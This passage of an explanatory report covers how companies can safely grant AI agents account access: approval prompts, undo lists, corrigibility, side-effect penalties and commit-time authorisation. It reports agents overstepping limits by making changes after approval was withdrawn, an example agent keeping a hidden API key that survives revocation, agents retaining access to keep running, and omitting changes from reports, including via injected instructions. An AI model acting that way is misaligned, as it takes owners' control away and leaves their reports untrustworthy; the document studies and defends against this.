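Real code reviews show a similar drift. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) follows 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents. Between their earlier and later reviews, approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, though better code could account for some of this change.

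Setting general rules in advance protected users less well than reviewing each action in the one direct comparison here. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided on each action individually. Another set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as deleting something or spending money. The group with rules blocked a share of the unwanted actions that was 20.1 percentage points lower.

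Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", which left the decision for later. In this group, 148 unwanted actions went ahead, 133 of them because the participant approved them when asked. "Never" is therefore the useful setting for an account owner to choose for changes the task doesn't need, such as new forwarding addresses. Withholding the scope that allows those changes prevents them more reliably.

Prompts may work better if they are rare and concern larger decisions. In Anthropic's data, users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) recommends showing in each prompt whether the user can recover from the action. That is sensible for lasting changes, but the paper doesn't test whether such prompts lead to better decisions.

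Narrow permissions can also stop an agent from doing useful work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls isolating an agent's tools "safe but high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability. POLAR's results in the shop show how much useful work a strict check can prevent. In Yan's study, however, participants let most of the required actions go ahead under all the permission systems. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tests approvals that cover only one exact effect. The agents completed all 97 ordinary tasks, with an average of 0.75 prompts per task, but the approvers were simulated, so the test doesn't show how real people would respond.

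None of these studies removed OAuth scopes from a working mail or file agent, so the effect on the agent's ability to complete tasks is unknown. The company can find out by starting with the narrowest scopes and noting which tasks fail. It can then add a scope for a particular task and remove it afterwards.

Waiting for approval can also cause an urgent task to fail. Among business customers who adopted Anthropic's automated check, its users submitted about 25% more code changes than others, which suggests that prompts slow people down, though the teams that chose it may have differed in other ways. Fewer prompts don't always save time. Yan's rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but didn't reliably reduce the total time people spent, including the time spent writing the rules. NaSh would save time by continuing with other work while a request waits, then presenting several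 requests together. Gyawali and colleagues expect this to reduce four prompts to one for one data-processing job.

There is little evidence about real emergencies. It is reasonable to let the agent make changes that the company can undo by restoring a saved copy, and to name a second approver for the rest. If neither approver is available, an employee with the necessary rights can make the change by hand. This is slower than using the agent, but creating one forwarding rule takes only about a minute.

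### What vendors publish about recovery

Agents are hard to compare on how well their changes can be undone, because public descriptions seldom cover this clearly. Shi and DiFranzo reviewed 63 such descriptions, of which 46 were research papers and 17 were other sources, such as technical documentation and governance frameworks.

| Topic | Clear | Partial | Unclear | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
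| Which tools the agent uses | 40 | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| Records of what it does | 37 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| Checks before important actions | 6 | 40 | 12 | 4 |
| Recovery | 2 | 38 | 20 | 2 |

Checks and recovery were each not applicable to one source. A description counted as recovery only if it explained how someone could stop, undo, compensate for or repair an effect outside the agent. Retrying the same task didn't count. Many of the partial descriptions explained only how to repair local effects, such as by restoring files from a snapshot, which doesn't address a notification that has already been sent.

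One person did most of the classification, and the two researchers chose technically detailed sources instead of a representative sample. The agents may also have recovery features that nobody has described publicly. Before granting access, the company should therefore ask the vendor which of the agent's changes it can undo, for how long and with whose permission. If the vendor can't answer for a particular kind of change, the company should withhold the scope that allows it or plan to repair such changes from its own records.

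## What to require of the agent itself

Withholding scopes and saving earlier settings help regardless of how the agent behaves. The company can also influence that behaviour through the instructions it gives and the vendor it chooses. If an agent stops when told to but doesn't report its changes, the owner may have to find them all, which can take days.

### Stopping is not the same as returning control

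*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction, even though its goals would normally give it a reason to resist. The paper's four conditions for corrigibility concern programmers and very capable future systems, but they also suit an account owner and an ordinary agent.

Suppose an agent that prepares a weekly sales report creates an API key so that a script can collect the figures, and tells nobody. When the owner orders the agent to stop, it stops at once. The owner then revokes the agent's OAuth grant, but the key still works.

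| Condition | How the agent did |
|---|---|
| Tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to change it or turn it off | It tolerated the order but didn't help to end its access |
| Don't manipulate or deceive the people in charge | It failed if it claimed that all its access had ended; silence is harder to judge |
| Repair broken safety measures, or at least report them | The key had made revocation incomplete, and the agent didn't report this |
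| Keep people able to correct or stop it, including any new agents or subsystems it creates | It failed, because the script can still use the account |

The agent has complied with the stop command without returning control. A test that only checks whether an agent stops would pass it.

Soares and colleagues show mathematically how an agent can obey a stop button and still have no reason to keep its creations stoppable. They consider an agent that chooses whichever action has the highest expected score. It receives a task score, *T*, if nobody presses the button and a shutdown score, *S*, if somebody does. To remove any reason to prevent or cause the press, one proposal adds a correction, *f*, to the shutdown score:

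*f* = expected *T* if nobody presses − expected *S* if somebody presses

Suppose the sales agent can choose between two keys. One ends with its grant, and the other keeps working and is slightly more convenient.

| | Key that ends with the grant | Key that keeps working |
|---|---|---|
| Task score, *T* | 10 | 11 |
| Shutdown score, *S* | 100 | 0 |
| Correction, *f* | −90 | 11 |
| Total if somebody presses the button | 10 | 11 |

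The agent chooses the lasting key for one extra point, although it does far worse on shutdown, because the correction cancels the loss, however large. Soares and colleagues mention a variant that avoids this failure but makes the agent act as if it held false beliefs. They knew of no method that met all their requirements.

The result shows that obeying a stop command and leaving nothing behind are separate requirements, so a company has to ask for both. It doesn't predict what today's language-model agents will do, because they don't follow an explicit formula like this.

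### One key, three explanations

A leftover key doesn't show why the agent created it. There are at least three possibilities:

| Cause | How the key came about | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | The agent needed the key for its task and never deleted it | Other tasks of the same kind |
| Injected instructions | A web page or email contained text telling the agent to create the key | Where the text came from, who received the key and which other agents read the same text |
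| The agent's own aims | The agent kept the key so that it could continue after a shutdown | Everything else it created, and any attempt to hide or replace it |

The owner should delete the key in all three cases, but the next step depends on the cause. Clearer instructions may prevent an accident but can't be relied on to stop an attacker. The agent's report is also weaker evidence in the last two cases, because injected text could have included an instruction to omit the key, and an agent trying to keep its access would have a reason to omit it.

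Soares and colleagues argue that an agent pursuing almost any goal can achieve more of it by continuing to run, so an agent could have a reason to keep its access without being hostile to its owner. But this argument is about incentives, and a forgotten key is not evidence that an agent was trying to keep its access. The run log may show whether the idea of keeping access first appeared in the owner's request, in something the agent read or in the agent's own plan.

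### Four duties for an agent

A company could put four duties in the agent's instructions and ask the vendor to support them:

1. Create no lasting means of access unless the owner asks for one.
2. Report every lasting change at the time of making it.
3. Give the owner a list explaining how to undo each change.
4. Don't resist the removal of a change, and don't recreate it afterwards.

The first duty should cover anything that would let someone use the account after the grant ends. If the instructions forbid only API keys, an agent could comply and still create a webhook or a second user account. Soares and colleagues raise a similar objection to penalising particular kinds of bad behaviour, which they say can lead an agent to look for something the penalty doesn't cover. They prefer to design an agent with no reason to look. An account owner can't redesign the model, but can word the duty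 broadly.

The agent must report during the task, because the owner may revoke access at any moment and a report saved for the end might never be sent. The agent should also update the undo list as it works, recording each item, its location, its earlier value, the steps for reversing the change and any deadline. For a key, the list should give the identifier but not the secret value, since anyone who read the secret could use it to get into the account.

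The owner can check the list against the inventories taken before and after the agent's work. If a new key appears in the second inventory but not in the list, the owner should investigate it and stop relying on the agent's reports.

The fourth duty would have prevented the earlier problem in which an agent found its forwarding rule missing and recreated it. An agent may not be able to tell a rule the owner deleted from one lost through a fault, so it should ask before replacing anything that has disappeared. If the missing item is a security alert, the agent should tell the owner immediately.

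These duties need limits too. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent told to preserve its shutdown behaviour "at all costs" could waste resources checking it repeatedly. A company can instead ask the agent to check each service once and report anything it couldn't confirm.

### Who should clean up

After the owner revokes its grant, the agent can't delete its own key or make other repairs. If it keeps the grant for the clean-up, it still has access.

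Soares and colleagues describe the same difficulty with an agent that has started constructing a building. People nearby may be in danger if the agent immediately stops controlling the heavy machinery, but if it has to take down everything it has built, parts of the agent must keep running for hours or days. They leave open what a safe shutdown should involve.

For an account, there are three main choices:

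| Who cleans up | Advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The agent, before revocation | It has the permissions and may have the best record of its changes | It could delete evidence, remove wanted work or create something new |
| The owner, after revocation | The agent no longer needs any access | The owner may miss something, and the work is slow |
| A separate service, after revocation | It can work quickly with narrow permissions of its own | It becomes another powerful credential, and a false list could make it delete the wrong things |

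Having the agent clean up before revocation makes sense when the company plans to end its access, for example because it is changing supplier. The company should first save the logs and the undo list and mark the changes it wants to keep. It can then give the agent a short deadline, revoke the grant when the deadline passes and check the result. If there are signs of injected instructions or deliberate concealment, the company should revoke the grant first and do the cleanup itself.

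A company that uses many agents could use a separate service to delete or restore items. The service should be limited to particular kinds of items, and the agent should have no control over it. Before acting, the service should check each entry the agent has listed against the provider's log. Otherwise, an agent could list a colleague's key as its own and have the service delete it.

### Penalties for side effects

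Developers can also train agents to leave fewer changes behind. An impact measure estimates how much an agent has changed its surroundings, and training subtracts a penalty for that change from the agent's reward. The measure needs a baseline, such as what would have happened if the agent had done nothing.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure how many situations the agent can no longer bring about. If *R*(*x*, *s*) is how easily the agent can reach situation *s* from *x*, the penalty is

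average over all *s* of max(*R*(baseline, *s*) − *R*(now, *s*), 0)

Suppose there are 100 possible situations, all reachable from the baseline. If deleting a folder makes 20 of them permanently unreachable, the penalty is 0.2. Creating an API key may make none of them unreachable, so its penalty could be zero.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, count gains in the agent's abilities as well as losses. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of extra goals and calculates how well it could achieve each one after an action, compared with doing nothing:

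reward − λ × (total change in ability ÷ total ability when doing nothing)

The number λ sets how strict the penalty is. Suppose the agent could score 4 and 6 on two extra goals after doing nothing, and 7 and 6 after creating a key. The scores change by a total of 3, and the scores after doing nothing add up to 10. With λ at 0.67, the default in Turner and colleagues' experiments, the penalty is 0.67 × 3/10, or about 0.2 points. A measure that counted only decreases in the scores would again give zero.

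Turner and colleagues count gains because an agent that avoids shutdown becomes better able to pursue its goals, which makes it harder to correct. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a simple simulated world where an agent could disable its own off switch. When they compared the agent's position with what it would have been had it never acted, the versions of the agent that counted only losses disabled the switch, while those that also counted gains did not. But counting gains can also discourage useful changes.

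An ability that matters only later is harder to catch. The basic version of Turner and colleagues' method failed their off-switch test because it looked only one step ahead. It gave a penalty of 1 for disabling the switch, whereas a direct comparison with being shut down would have given 250. A leftover key is hard to catch for the same reason, because it makes little difference until the owner revokes the grant. Turner and colleagues suggest comparing outcomes over several steps.

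The main objection to these penalties is that an agent rewarded for leaving no trace may undo the result its user wanted. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it broke. Under some of the penalties, the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. Similarly, an agent could share a folder with an auditor, earn its reward and then remove the auditor's access.

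Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step, instead of doing nothing from the start, solved the vase problem but also removes the agent's reason to tidy up. Vika (2020), in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, gives the example of an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. Once the door is open, the new baseline includes an open door, so the agent has no reason to close it. Similarly, an agent might take a penalty for creating a temporary key but gain nothing by deleting it.

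The agent should keep the auditor's access, which is the purpose of its task, and delete the temporary key, which was only a means to it. Vika suggests rewarding the agent for as long as the task remains done, so that it would lose reward by undoing the result. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) object that this could also encourage harmful side effects, that many tasks have no clear end, and that continuing rewards would give the agent a reason to avoid shutdown. They considered the problem unsolved.

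The experiments used small grid worlds, and Krakovna and colleagues say their exact measure is impractical in anything more complex. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt the idea to language-model agents by using scores from several overseers, such as smaller models, instead of the extra goals. More simply, an account owner can say at the start which changes are results to keep and which are temporary, and the undo list can label each change accordingly.

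### When approval changes during a task

An agent may follow its instructions and still act without permission, because it often reads an approval some time before it acts. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) examined 17 security advisories about the agent products OpenClaw, Cursor and Claude Code. All the flaws have since been fixed.

In 12 of the 17 advisories, the product did something the approval had never covered. For example, Claude Code could install a different version of a plugin from the one the user had approved. In the other five, the approval remained in force after something important had changed. OpenClaw could run a script that someone had rewritten since it was approved, and it could run a queued action after the owner had tightened the policy. Thirteen of the advisories concern OpenClaw, so they don't show how common such flaws are across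 agents.

Santos-Grueiro then tested how five language models respond when permission ends during a task. The agents worked on 18 simulated tasks that involved lasting changes to services. Their instructions allowed a change only while the approval, and the conditions behind it, still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of those conditions. Depending on the run, the agent received no signal, received a notice or had a tool for checking the current status. The table shows how often agents completed the task through an unauthorised change when the service itself didn't check.

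| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

The totals for Claude Fable 5 are smaller because its provider refused some of the requests. In 22 of the 36 cases without a signal, the agent had no way to discover the change, so the figures for those cases don't measure disobedience alone. In the other 14, a routine check of the current records would have revealed the change, but GPT-5.6 Sol still made an unauthorised change in eight.

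Notices helped every model, and three of the five almost always obeyed them. Most of Qwen's failures after a notice happened because it had sent the change together with its preparations, before the notice could arrive. The status tool helped only if the agent used it, which GPT-5.6 Sol did in 34 of 36 runs and Qwen never did.

A company should therefore ask whether the vendor's agent receives a notice when someone withdraws an approval, and whether it checks again before making a lasting change. Neither is enough by itself. In a separate test with LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents, the owner changed the relevant facts after the model had requested an action but before the framework carried it out. All 28 changes went through, and even a model that followed every instruction couldn't have reacted, because it had no turn in between.

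A task can also look successful when the agent acted without permission. Santos-Grueiro withdrew permission just before the agent's first change in three simulated customer-service tasks. Four of the models still completed all three, and the benchmark's official scoring gave them full marks because it was based only on the final database.

### Checking permission at the last moment

Santos-Grueiro's remedy is commit-time authorization, in which the service checks the agent's authority in the same indivisible step that makes the change. Nobody can then withdraw the approval between the check and the change. The service requires evidence that:

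- the approval is still valid and covers this exact change
- the facts behind the approval haven't changed
- any steps that had to come first are complete
- the request matches the approved target, action and content
- nobody has cancelled the task or the part of it that the agent is carrying out

A policy can leave out conditions that don't apply, but all the evidence must belong to the same approval. Suppose approval A covers version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket moves to version 8, and the owner gives approval B for that version, then revokes it. A service that checked each fact separately could allow the change because approval A is still valid and version 8 is current, even though no valid approval covers version 8.

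In a coding test, three of the models tried to publish software after the owner had silently revoked permission. All 12 attempts succeeded without a check of the approval, and none succeeded with one. In 11 of the 12 runs with the check, the agent went on to publish to a separate test site, which the instructions had named as an alternative and for which it still had permission. Santos-Grueiro's software for selecting an approval added less than a millisecond on average to an operation of about 50 milliseconds.

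The check is similar to Zhu and Wang's fence, since both refuse an action at the last point where a service can still stop it. It has limits that matter for clean-up:

- It can't recall information or undo a change that the owner had validly approved.
- It doesn't cover anything that bypasses the service.
- If one service issues the approval and another makes the change, the first can issue a single-use permission with an expiry time. That permission may still work for a short while after the owner revokes the original approval.

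If the owner had approved the sales agent's API key, commit-time authorization would have let the agent create it. For the key to stop working when the owner revoked the grant, the service would also have to check the original approval every time someone used the key.

Single-use permissions might also help with clean-up. After revoking the agent's grant, an owner could authorise one exact action, such as deleting a particular key within ten minutes, and the service would refuse everything else. Santos-Grueiro doesn't test this use. It would be suitable if the agent had only forgotten about the key, but an owner who suspects concealment should still delete the key personally.

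Before trusting an agent with a real account, a company can use a spare account to test whether the agent meets these duties. It can ask the agent to create a mail filter and a temporary key, withdraw approval halfway through, and compare the agent's undo list with what is in the account. It can then delete the filter, leave the agent running and see whether the filter comes back.
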